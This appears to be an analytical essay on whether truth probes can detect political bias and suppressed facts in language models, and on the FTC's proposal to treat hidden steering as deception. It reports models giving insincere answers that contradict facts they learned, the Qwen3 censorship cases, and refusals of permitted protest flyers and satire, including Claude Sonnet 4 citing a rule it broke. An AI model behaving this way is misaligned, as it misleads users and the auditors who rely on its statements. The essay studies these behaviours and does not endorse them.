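In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training documents of three open models and found between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Only about 5 percent of the documents used in the first stage of training leaned either way. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the data at 0.88. If "truth" inside a model amounts to the most frequent answer, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' tiny model, a probe could give a high reading to a claim that most of the text repeats, whether or not it is correct. However, Ceron and colleagues studied policy positions, not facts, and the correlation does not prove that the text caused the models' stances.

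These two explanations also differ on when the tilt appears. Hagendorff says it appears mainly during the later training that makes a model helpful and honest, while Ceron and colleagues found that most models already had it before that stage.

**The labels may be politically biased.** A probe learns whatever distinction its labels draw. This explanation is weak for the persona study, whose training statements were uncontroversial, but it would become important if a developer added disputed claims to the training set to improve a probe's performance on politics. People's truth ratings can also depend on the speaker's party. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowd workers overrated the truth of statements from one Australian party and underrated those from its rival, but it found no such difference between the two main American parties.

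**The probe may track endorsement**, meaning what the model's current persona would assert, rather than what the model registers as true. This fits the persona study well. Liberals and conservatives agree about who directed a film, so a probe that tracked endorsement would stay accurate on ordinary facts and swing with the persona on contested ones. Lampinen and colleagues added "opposite day" examples to their training data because a probe trained only on plain questions had reversed its readings within a few exchanges. The probes in the persona study had no comparable training.

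A probe could also pick up some other feature that correlates with party. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, and it distinguished Republican from Democratic text with an AUROC of 0.945. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the model used both here and in the main persona experiments, therefore clearly carry a party signal.

Whether truth probes use that signal is less certain. Researchers can check by comparing directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they are identical, 0 when unrelated and −1 when opposite. Sturgeon and colleagues found a cosine of −0.003 between the truth direction and the one that separated claims their characters would accept from claims they would reject. That counts against the endorsement explanation, at least for historical claims. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, did find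 an overlap between truth and the social status of a person's job. The cosine between low status and falsehood was −0.24 in the deep layers of one model before its later training, and the model was slightly more lenient towards claims by people such as line cooks. Later training removed the overlap and turned the leniency into slight suspicion. The model's judgments changed by less than one percentage point, and none of seven commercial models showed that suspicion.

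### Why the probe cannot choose between them

A simplified formula shows the difficulty. Suppose a probe's score before squeezing is

s = αT + βP

where T is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and P is +1 for a claim the left endorses and −1 for one the right endorses. The weight α measures how far the probe responds to truth, and β how far it responds to party. Ordinary facts have no party, so P is 0 for all of them, and perfect accuracy on ordinary facts reveals nothing about β.

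Suppose that every left-endorsed claim on a test list is true and every right-endorsed one is false. A probe that responds only to truth (α = 2, β = 0) gives a reading of 0.88 for the left's claims and 0.12 for the right's, and so does a probe that responds only to party (α = 0, β = 2). The two probes give different readings only on a false claim that the left endorses or a true one that the right endorses. For the false left-endorsed claim, the truth probe returns 0.12 and the party probe 0.88. Someone can deliberately include such claims only if they know which ones they are.

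Real probes probably respond to a mixture of influences, and testing each explanation requires different outside evidence. Independent research on the claims can help show whether one side is more often wrong. Counting how often the training text asserts and denies each claim would help test whether the probe tracks that frequency, although most developers do not publish the text. To test whether the readings depend on who labeled the statements, researchers could have a different panel relabel them and then refit the probe. Researchers can test for endorsement by comparing readings across personas, but a reading that holds steady under every persona may still be incorrect, because a lean in the training text could also hold it steady.

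*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) argues that the left lean found in many studies of chatbots may be an artefact of tests that force the model to agree or disagree. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B laid out several perspectives when Tam gave it open-ended sentences to complete. A two-way truth probe resembles the forced-choice tests because it must place every claim somewhere between true and false.

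Her results also show that the midpoint of a probe's scale may not carry over to new material. She applied a party probe trained on tweets to the 84 open-ended prompts. For the chat version, almost all the prompts scored on the Republican side, yet its answers were balanced. Similarly, even if 0.5 was the right dividing line for statements about films, a reading of 0.6 for a political claim may not mean "more likely true than false". Comparing a claim with its opposite reduces this problem, since a shift in the midpoint affects both.

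### The labels are what is in dispute

Measuring a probe's accuracy on a contested claim requires first labeling the claim true or false, which means deciding the dispute. Anyone who rejects that label has no reason to accept the test, and people would hardly need the probe if they all agreed on the label.

Suppose two panels label 100 contested claims and agree on 70. A probe matches 63 of the 70 agreed labels. On the other 30 claims, it matches panel A's label 22 times and panel B's 8 times. The probe is therefore 85 percent accurate by panel A's labels and 71 percent accurate by panel B's. The gap comes entirely from the disputed claims, and further measurement of the model's activations would not close it.

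Researchers usually deal with this by relying on an authority to decide what counts as true. AlDahoul and Zaki took their labels from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), which tests how models handle disputed history, treats scholarly consensus as the true version. Both choices are reasonable for research, but a good score then means that a model's answers match those of PolitiFact or historians. A government that already rejects the historians' account will not change its mind because a probe's results match it.

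Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a probe is meant to recover what a model has learned, which can differ from the human knowledge recorded in labels. When a probe's reading contradicts a label, either the model has learned something else or the probe has failed, and the comparison doesn't show which.

The sincerity question partly avoids this circularity, because answering it doesn't require knowing the truth. An auditor can compare the probe's reading with the answers the model gives consistently to neutral questions. However, those answers depend on who the model infers is asking, so the auditor should vary the apparent questioner as well as the wording.

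### Claims that were settled later

Researchers can avoid controversial labels by using claims that people once disputed and now agree on. They can then ask what a probe would have reported during the dispute.

Current models have been trained on text that records how the dispute ended. Sturgeon and colleagues used aether claims to show that a historical persona barely changes probe readings on settled questions, but their model had learned from a century of physics textbooks that the aether does not exist. Their results therefore don't show how a probe would behave while the evidence is still coming in.

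A model trained only on old text would avoid that problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes language models whose training data stop at fixed historical dates. Continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 and most geologists rejected until the 1960s, would make a good test. Researchers could fit a truth probe to the 1913 model using facts that were uncontroversial at the time, then score the statement that the continents move. A low score could correctly reflect what the model had learned and still be wrong about the Earth. With enough such cases, researchers could estimate how often probes match the view that eventually prevailed and how often they match the majority view of the time.

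Such a test would need careful checks for later text in the training data. The researchers behind the 1913 model tested it on 2,344 historical events, measuring how improbable the model rated a description of each event and whether it could give the date. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff can still come from a modern account that slipped into the training data. Using recent claims instead is not much safer. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 judged claims made after its training cutoff more accurately than earlier ones, at 80 percent versus 66 percent. One possible reason is that a new claim can concern an old event already covered in the training data.

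Settled disputes are also an unusual sample because they ended when evidence arrived that nearly everyone accepted. Many political disputes continue because that has not happened. Continental drift divided geologists but not political parties, and no government had a stake in the outcome. Success on a hundred such cases would be a reason to trust a probe more on open scientific questions, but a weaker reason to trust it on a claim about election fraud, where much of the training text comes from people who want one answer to win.

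## Can a probe show that a model was trained to repeat an official line?

A probe can add to the evidence that training suppressed something a model had learned, but in the most detailed study so far, other methods gave stronger evidence. Asking the model to check its own answer worked about as well as the probe or better. An auditor can find suppression without deciding whether the disputed claim is true, because the finding is about the model. It is much harder to show who caused the suppression and why.

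A model may repeat an official line because later training taught it not to state conflicting claims it had learned from its training text. This is suppression, and it makes the model's answers insincere. A model may also repeat the line because its training text carried it so consistently that the model learned little else. In this case, called absorption, its answers are sincere even if they are wrong. A perfect truth probe would give the official claim a low reading after suppression and a high one after absorption.

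### The censored-model experiments

Casademunt and colleagues studied suppression in two Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content.

The researchers began with 960 questions on 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Great Leap Forward and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. They kept the 100 questions that the larger model answered least accurately, used 10 to tune their methods and tested on the other 90. A refusal counted as half accurate, so the selection favoured questions the model answered falsely over those it declined to answer. Because the selected questions were unusually difficult, the error rates do not represent Qwen3's answers about China in general.

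To get reference facts, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and split them into single claims. They kept claims that appeared at least three times and that Gemini 3 Flash also judged correct, which left more than 1,500. For example, the reference facts for a question about why the dissident Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008 include his role in drafting Charter 08, a manifesto calling for democratic freedoms.

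### The probe against a plain question

The researchers trained the probe on the 306 pairs of exchanges about unrelated facts and set its threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat. But they used answers to the 10 tuning questions to choose the layer and the wording of the instructions in those pairs, so the probe was not wholly independent of the subject.

For comparison, each model judged whether its own answer, presented as another model's, was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of untruthful answers flagged and the share of truthful answers passed, so random guessing gives 50 percent.

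| Model and method | Untruthful answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model, probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
| 32B model, asked about its answer | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| 8B model, probe | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| 8B model, asked about its answer | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |

The 1 percent threshold did not carry over to political answers. If an auditor scored 500 truthful and 500 untruthful answers from the larger model, the probe would flag about 429 of the untruthful ones and 215 of the truthful ones, so a third of its flags would be wrong. For the smaller model, only about 4 percent of flags would be wrong. An auditor could not have predicted this difference without labelled answers on the same subjects.

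Ordinary chat is rarely about political repression, so the larger model's probe may have responded to the subject as well as to dishonesty. The "untruthful" group also includes both lies and answers that left out most of the reference facts without contradicting any.

Asking the model directly also has weaknesses. When the researchers continued the same conversation and asked the smaller model whether it had just said anything inaccurate, balanced accuracy fell to 34.4 percent. The model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. A developer who expected such questions could also train a model to call its official answers accurate. A probe might be most useful against a model trained this way, but these experiments did not include such a model.

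Still, an outsider can question a model without access to its activations, and anyone can read the reply. The probe's main contribution here is scientific. Although it was trained on sentences about subjects like whales, it separated many truthful from untruthful answers about Chinese politics, which suggests that the models represent some of their official answers as false.

### Facts that came back

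The strongest evidence of suppression came from interventions that changed the models' answers. Casademunt and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and counted a fact as surfaced if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. The smaller model surfaced 26 percent of the reference facts before general honesty training and 73 percent after it. The share it contradicted fell from 44 to 20 percent.

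The honesty training used conversations in which a user asks whether the assistant's previous answer was honest and the assistant replies candidly. None of them dealt with the censored topics (one was about preparing for an English exam), so the model must have learned facts such as who drafted Charter 08 before this training. Qwen3-32B generated the training answers, so an American model did not supply these facts during the honesty training either.

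The gain was smaller for the 32B model, whose answers included 69 percent of the facts before the same training and 77 percent after it. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese model, rose from 26 to 92 percent without further training when the sensitive question came after correct answers to unrelated factual questions.

These results show that the models had learned the claims, but not quite that they registered them as true. A model can learn that foreign critics make a claim, and honesty training might shift it towards a persona that speaks like those critics. Training the larger model on ordinary chat data also raised its honesty scores, but training it on the same questions with answers from a DeepSeek model did not. The researchers therefore suggest that the original chat data may have helped the models adopt "non-Chinese values". That explanation remains possible for the main honesty training,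 but it fits less well there because a Chinese model wrote the answers used in that training.

### American models as the reference

American models took part in nearly every stage of this study. They supplied and checked the reference facts, wrote the questions, helped select them and graded the answers. The prompt for extracting facts also told the model that Chinese language models "heavily censor" sensitive information.

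*Telling FIBS* (2026), a newer probe study, also depends on an American model in its test of political censorship. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labels each answer truthful, deceptive or a refusal, and the researchers drop the refusals. Claude's instructions list subjects such as Tibet and Taiwan independence and describe them as topics that models aligned with the Chinese government are often trained to censor. Giving the judge this expectation strengthens the objection that American systems are judging Chinese ones.

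The objection could mean that some reference facts are false. A second American model offers limited protection, since the two models probably learned from much of the same text and may share its errors. It could also mean that the list is slanted even though each entry is true. An answer about Tibet that discussed new railways but left out political prisoners would score poorly, and that score depends on someone's judgment that the prisoners matter more to the question.

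Checking facts against independent sources addresses much of the complaint about false facts. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) uses 31 facts on eight sensitive topics, which the researchers checked against the BBC, Reuters and academic sources. An 8-billion-parameter model strongly preferred the true statement that the government sent military forces against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square to three false alternatives. But it failed on the statement that discussion of the massacre is censored in mainland China. Suppression can therefore affect one fact about an event but not another, so a single reading for "Tiananmen" would mean little.

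Someone who distrusts Western models may also distrust the BBC and Reuters. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss facts about its own official acts, such as the reference fact that Chinese authorities charged Liu Xiaobo with "inciting subversion of state power". Auditors could report results separately for facts that Chinese official sources confirm, so that at least part of the test would not depend on foreign sources.

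This reply works for orders, arrests, charges and other events that leave records, but less well for causes and characterisations. Another reference fact is that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 police operation at a Hong Kong metro station "further entrenched public suspicion". That is a judgment about why people distrusted the police, and a photograph or a court file cannot settle it.

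The objection is weaker against the finding that the model suppresses claims than against a judgment about whether those claims are true. American models selected the claims to look for, but Qwen3 produced the statements after training on answers from another Qwen3 model. Even if a reference claim were false, its reappearance after that training would show that the model had learned it and usually did not state it. The list's slant does affect how much suppression the auditor finds and on which subjects.

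### Official lines without a censor

Some models repeat official positions although nobody appears to have trained them to do so. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. They also found that, across countries, models were more favourable towards governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They attribute this to state-controlled media's influence on the training text, although the cross-country comparison is only a correlation.

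*AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives an example from the study. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots' output.

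If the model absorbed the official claim from its training text, a high probe reading for that claim would be evidence against the charge that the model is insincere. The reading would not rule out state influence, which would have come through the newspapers and websites in that text. Researchers would need to examine the text to trace that influence.

The same Associated Press report mainly covers *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board's July 2026 study of political criticism. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from six companies and classified 13,524 responses. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It sent all the requests in English from an Australian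 internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the user.

When the Board asked for protest flyers and satirical poems, the models refused on average 14 percent of requests about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. The rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16 and 59 percent respectively, and Llama 4 Maverick refused none and 30 percent. GPT-5.2 refused 23 and 24 percent, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

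Local law does not explain the whole pattern. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. The models were also no more likely to refuse to give an opinion about a restrictive government than about a permissive one. The Board says it cannot determine the cause, which could be biases in the training data, the combined effect of several training methods, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these.

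The models' own explanations do not help much. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, saying it could not target specific world leaders, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five requested flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board could show that the model did not follow its stated rule by comparing its answers, without looking at any activations.

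These refusals are poorly suited to a truth probe. Responding to a request for a satirical poem does not require the model to say whether anything is true, so declining is neither a lie nor evidence of a suppressed fact. A probe could score factual claims about the same rulers, but a high reading for "Thailand punishes criticism of its king" would be consistent with every cause the Board lists.

### America.gov

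The US government's chatbot also began refusing questions it had first answered. When asked about the 2020 election on launch day, it said that official federal sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed" the outcome. Weissert reported that the answers began to change while President Trump was still speaking at the launch event. The chatbot then said it could not answer "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached.

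The chatbot's answers were inconsistent the next day. At about 9:15 a.m., it refused to tell Lotz who won in 2020, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, it was answering Lotz's question again. The headline on Weissert's report said the White House had made the chatbot stop, but the article described only the change in the chatbot's answers. The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings.

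The experts Lotz consulted offered several possible causes:

- Someone may have changed the hidden instructions that tell the chatbot how to behave.
- The question may lie close to what the model treats as too political, so that chance decides whether it answers.
- The site runs on both Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and the two may handle the question differently.
- The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so some users may have received old ones.

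A high probe reading for "Joe Biden won the 2020 election" during the refusals could not have distinguished between these four explanations, because all of them predict a high reading. Under Bayes' rule, a reading multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the reading's probabilities under each. If a high reading has a probability of 0.95 under both new instructions and chance, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

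An auditor with access to the models could have learned a little more by probing them on the statement with and without the hidden instructions. If the reading dropped when the instructions were present, that would show they affected the model's activations. But instructions can shift readings by giving the model a persona, without changing what it has learned. It would be simpler to read the instructions. Dated copies of them, and records of which model handled each request and which answers came from storage, could have distinguished the four explanations without a probe.

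Another difference is that Qwen3 gave false answers, whereas the America.gov chatbot reportedly refused to answer, without denying that Biden had won. A model that refuses to discuss an election may be withholding information, but it has not made an insincere statement about the result.

### What it takes to show suppression

An auditor can show that a model is suppressing a claim without deciding whether the official position is true. To show this, the auditor needs evidence that the model usually denies or omits the claim in ordinary use but states it when the auditor changes something unrelated to the subject. Nothing in the auditor's method may supply the claim. The result should also hold across several wordings of the question and several identities for the person asking.

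The auditor also needs to rule out a general shift towards criticising the government. The Qwen3 study could not separate recovered knowledge from such a shift because it tracked only claims that its checkers had accepted as correct. An auditor could add false claims that would be equally damaging to Beijing. For the smaller model, the rate for documented facts rose from 26 to 73 percent after honesty training. If the rate for false claims rose from 4 to 9 percent, subtracting that 5-point rise from the 47-point rise would leave 42 points that a general shift does not explain. If it rose from 4 to 50 percent, only 1 point would be left.

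This check requires some facts that both sides accept, but the disputed claim need not be one of them. An auditor can establish the pattern on arrests and charges that Chinese records confirm, then look for the same pattern on a disputed death toll. Finding it there would show that the model had learned a figure it normally leaves out of its answers, though that figure could still be wrong.

A probe can provide supporting evidence in this procedure. If the model denies a claim but states it after honesty training, and the probe gives the claim a high reading throughout, suppression is a more likely explanation than a change of persona. If the reading is low throughout, the model may only have learned that other people make the claim. The auditor should report the probe's false positive rate on political answers as well as on ordinary chat.

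Showing that training caused the suppression also requires comparing versions of the model from before and after its later training. Developers have these versions, but outsiders often do not. A restriction may also come from a filter outside the model, which leaves the model's activations unchanged. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models trained on its output, which suggests that the censorship is in the model itself and not just in a filter on the online service. Casademunt and colleagues found that one of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, built on Meta's Llama, gave false answers much less often than DeepSeek-R1 did, so the censorship may be only partly passed on.

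Suppression alone does not show that the official position is wrong. Developers also train models not to repeat false claims that are common online, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Suppose a model learned that claim from web forums and was then trained to give the health agencies' answer, and an auditor's method brought the claim back. The auditor would be right to report suppression even though the health agencies' answer is correct.

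There is fairly strong evidence that the Qwen3 models had learned many facts about Chinese politics that they usually omitted or contradicted. Showing that Alibaba intended this, or that officials asked for it, would require training records, correspondence or witnesses.

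## May a government decide what counts as an accurate answer?

American law lets the government punish a company for false claims about its product, but gives it little power to decide which answers on disputed subjects are accurate. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed treating some hidden steering of AI models as a false claim about a product. In such a case, a truth probe might show that a model gave one answer while representing another as true. That would be evidence about the model's sincerity, but the FTC would still need a standard for judging whether the answer was accurate.

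### The FTC's theory

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that would affect the consumer's decisions. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this test to AI in three steps:

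1. AI companies have told consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC cites marketing such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Consumers rely on that message. The FTC cites a figure that more than 90 percent of users do not check AI answers.
3. A company that designs its system to put some undisclosed objective ahead of accuracy therefore misleads its customers, whatever its motive.

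According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the theory does not cover wrong answers caused by a model's technical limits. It covers deliberate design choices, such as training a model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts. A company may still make such a choice if it tells users clearly and keeps telling them, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

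The proposal grew out of two executive orders. President Trump signed Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It covers models that federal agencies buy. Order 14365, signed that December, directed the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. The FTC argues that a developer might distort accurate outputs to avoid liability under that law, and that federal law overrides conflicting state laws.

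Both FTC commissioners voted to publish the proposal, and comments closed on July 31, 2026. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final statement would only give companies the agency's reading of existing law, which a court could reject.

### How a probe could become evidence

The theory depends on the FTC being able to distinguish deliberate steering from error. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks how the agency would know that an answer reflects a political agenda and not a mistake or hallucination.

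A probe seems to offer a way to tell a mistake from a steered answer. Suppose a state audit found 1,200 errors in the voter rolls, and a chatbot answers that the audit found none. If the model never learned the figure, the answer was probably a mistake. But if a probe gives "The audit found 1,200 errors" a high reading, the model appears to have had the right answer and given another. An FTC lawyer could argue that technical limits do not explain the wrong answer, so the developer must have steered it.

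That inference overlooks other causes of a gap. It also misses steering that leaves no gap, as these cases show:

| What produced the answer | Likely reading for the answer | Would the FTC's theory cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model to deny a fact it had learned | Low | Yes, if undisclosed |
| The developer trained the model not to repeat a common false belief it had learned | Low | Probably not, because the answer became more accurate |
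| The model learned a false claim from its training text | High | No |
| The developer secretly removed sources it disliked before training | High | Probably, if this made answers less accurate |
| The model told the user what the user wanted to hear | Unreliable | Only if the developer designed it to |

The first two cases produce the same gap, and telling them apart requires knowing the facts. For the voter rolls, the FTC could point to the published audit. If the question were whether immigration raises crime, the FTC would have to choose a measure, decide what the evidence shows and defend its choice as the accurate answer, all without help from the probe.

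False alarms are another problem. Suppose a developer has steered 50 of 1,000 answers. At the error rates that Casademunt and colleagues measured for the larger Qwen3 model, a probe would flag about 43 of those 50 and about 409 of the other 950, so fewer than one in ten flagged answers would be steered. At the smaller model's rates, just over half would be. A court would also have to decide whether to admit the probe's readings as evidence, as courts have with lie detectors.

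A narrower kind of case would not need a general standard of accuracy. If a company advertised that its model never states anything it internally represents as false, a gap between the model's statements and the probe's readings would bear directly on that promise. The FTC would have to show that the probe worked, but it would not have to show which side was right about immigration. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) recommends a similar limit. Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, would confine the theory to things the agency can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named.

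As with the Qwen3 models, company records or witnesses would have to prove that the developer chose to steer the answers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, seems to favour records, at least for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* quotes him as insisting that "audit trails tell the real story". A probe could still help investigators decide which records to demand.

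### The case for the proposal

Users cannot see what a developer trained a model to do, so someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a mortgage often has no easy way to detect a hidden objective. The FTC already brings cases over false claims about AI. It acted against DoNotPay, which had said its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when testing put the figure at 53 percent for general text. It seems the same law should apply to a company that promises to pursue accuracy but secretly pursues something else.

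The proposal also lets companies build a model with any outlook, as long as they disclose that outlook. Sayyed supports several parts of the proposal, including the rule that motive is irrelevant, the requirement for prominent disclosure and the exception for hallucinations.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, is more favourable. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls the proposal "an important step" but says it overlooks foreign governments that flood the web with material to influence AI models. FDD wants companies to keep records of their main data sources and to tell users when an answer relies heavily on an adversarial government's media. These measures would not require anyone to decide whether the material is true. A probe would do little to detect this kind of influence, because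 a model that has absorbed a claim represents it internally as true.

The weakest part of the FTC's case is the promise it says companies have made. Sayyed argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery under the FTC's own rules, meaning exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take literally. He adds that the 90 percent figure may show that people rely on AI answers, but it does not show what they expect about training. The FTC concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. Its main evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. Sayyed suggests that the FTC use its power to demand information from companies before it finalises the statement.

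### Objections from two political directions

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, filed a joint comment asking the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Their objections include a technical one, that the FTC wrongly assumes a model has an original, accurate state that developers then distort. A raw text predictor follows its training text, whether or not that text is correct, and developers must make further choices, such as which answers to reward, to turn it into an assistant.

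This objection also limits what a probe can show. An auditor could find that a probe's readings changed after the later training, but the earlier version of the model is no more a standard of truth than the later one. The objection does not rule out every case, because the groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong. They reject the idea that a whole model can be accurate or inaccurate, which they compare to calling a search engine's ranking "accurate".

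Their second objection is that the FTC has singled out one side of a political debate. Its examples of hidden objectives include "so-called 'equity'" and the correction of historical injustices. The groups point out that a future Commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety, and say they would oppose that too. Sayyed also finds the examples one-sided. A model that refuses a request for safety reasons also steers users away from what they wanted, yet the FTC exempts limits for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content the Constitution does not protect. He thinks those exemptions may be sensible policy but says they do not follow from deception law.

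The groups also warn that informal pressure may lead a company unsure what is allowed to change its model to avoid an investigation, and no court would ever review the change. The groups cite *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable. The commission had no power to ban books, but distributors stopped selling the titles it listed. The Supreme Court held that the commission's practice was unconstitutional censorship. A probe could add to such pressure if an official could get a company to retrain its model just by mentioning a bad reading.

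Cato and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, share the FTC's concern about state AI laws. Cato argues that Colorado's law violates developers' free speech. *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 AI-related laws are pending across the country, most of them in the states, and calls on Congress to set a national framework. But R Street opposes "algorithmic speech policing at the federal level", and Cato does not want the FTC to become an "arbiter of truth".

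Cato asks whether the FTC could also have acted against Fox News for its old motto, "Fair & Balanced", which many Americans thought was untrue. It also points out that users disagree about what a fair answer looks like, so any answer about gun rights or immigration will disappoint a large group of them. Its example of Anthropic's Fable 5 model is less convincing. After the government blocked the model over security concerns, Anthropic re-released it with a system that sends some risky requests to weaker models. Cato says the FTC's theory would make this deceptive, but the exemption for cybersecurity could cover at least part of the system.

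The FTC's argument against Colorado's law has a separate problem. Sayyed notes that a company could adjust its model as Colorado requires and tell users it has done so. The FTC says clear disclosure prevents deception, so by the FTC's own reasoning the company could obey both governments.

### What the Supreme Court has decided

The First Amendment restricts what the government may do about speech, but it does not require private companies to be neutral. Three Supreme Court cases come up repeatedly in the comments.

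West Virginia expelled children who refused, for religious reasons, to salute the flag. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the US Supreme Court ruled for the children and wrote that no official can "prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other matters of opinion. The case concerned forced speech about beliefs, so it weighs against requiring a company to endorse an official view. The Court did not decide whether a government may correct a plain factual error.

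*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) deals more directly with accuracy. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. The Court struck down the federal law that made his lie a crime. No opinion won a majority, but the leading one rejected a general government power to punish false statements, while leaving fraud laws in place. The FTC's argument therefore depends on hidden steering resembling fraud, in which a seller misleads a buyer about a product. Its critics say the agency is claiming the general power that opinion rejected.

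The most recent of the three, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expression, and that the government may not "un-bias" a private company's selection. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the same reasoning protects a developer's choices about training. Sayyed is more cautious, because *Moody* did not decide the status of AI and Justice Barrett raised it as an open question. Courts may also treat chatbots differently from platforms, because a chatbot writes new text instead of arranging users' posts.

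Some of what AI systems produce is not speech in this sense. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, also opposes the proposal, but it separates expressive outputs such as essays and satire from decisions about jobs, loans and housing. It argues that discrimination in those decisions is conduct, which states may regulate. The government already polices accuracy in some of these areas. For example, the FTC took action against RealPage, whose automated tenant-screening tool had wrongly linked some applicants to criminal records. Deciding that case required a finding about what was accurate, but whether a particular person had a conviction could be checked against court records, and most political disputes cannot be settled by checking a comparable record.

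The government has more freedom to require disclosure, within limits. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think a rule to publish system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, might pass this test. The prompts already exist, and publishing them does not force a company to describe its values as a departure from accuracy. The groups consider current benchmarks too unreliable for mandatory disclosure. By the same standard, probes are not ready either. A company might one day have to publish a probe's score and method, but a required notice that "this model does not say what it believes" would force the company to adopt a disputed interpretation of that score.

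### Buying a model and regulating one

The government has much more freedom as a customer. Order 14319 requires the language models that agencies buy to meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it names ideas the administration objects to, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys, because a government can generally choose what speech it adopts as its own. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that the government runs itself, such as the one on America.gov. The three groups object to using the FTC to apply the same list of disfavoured ideas to the private market.

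An agency could write a probe test into a contract, with agreed labels and an agreed threshold. A company that disliked the terms could decline to bid, whereas it cannot opt out of an enforcement action. The labels could still be wrong, and a ministry that wanted a model to flatter the government could choose labels to produce that result.

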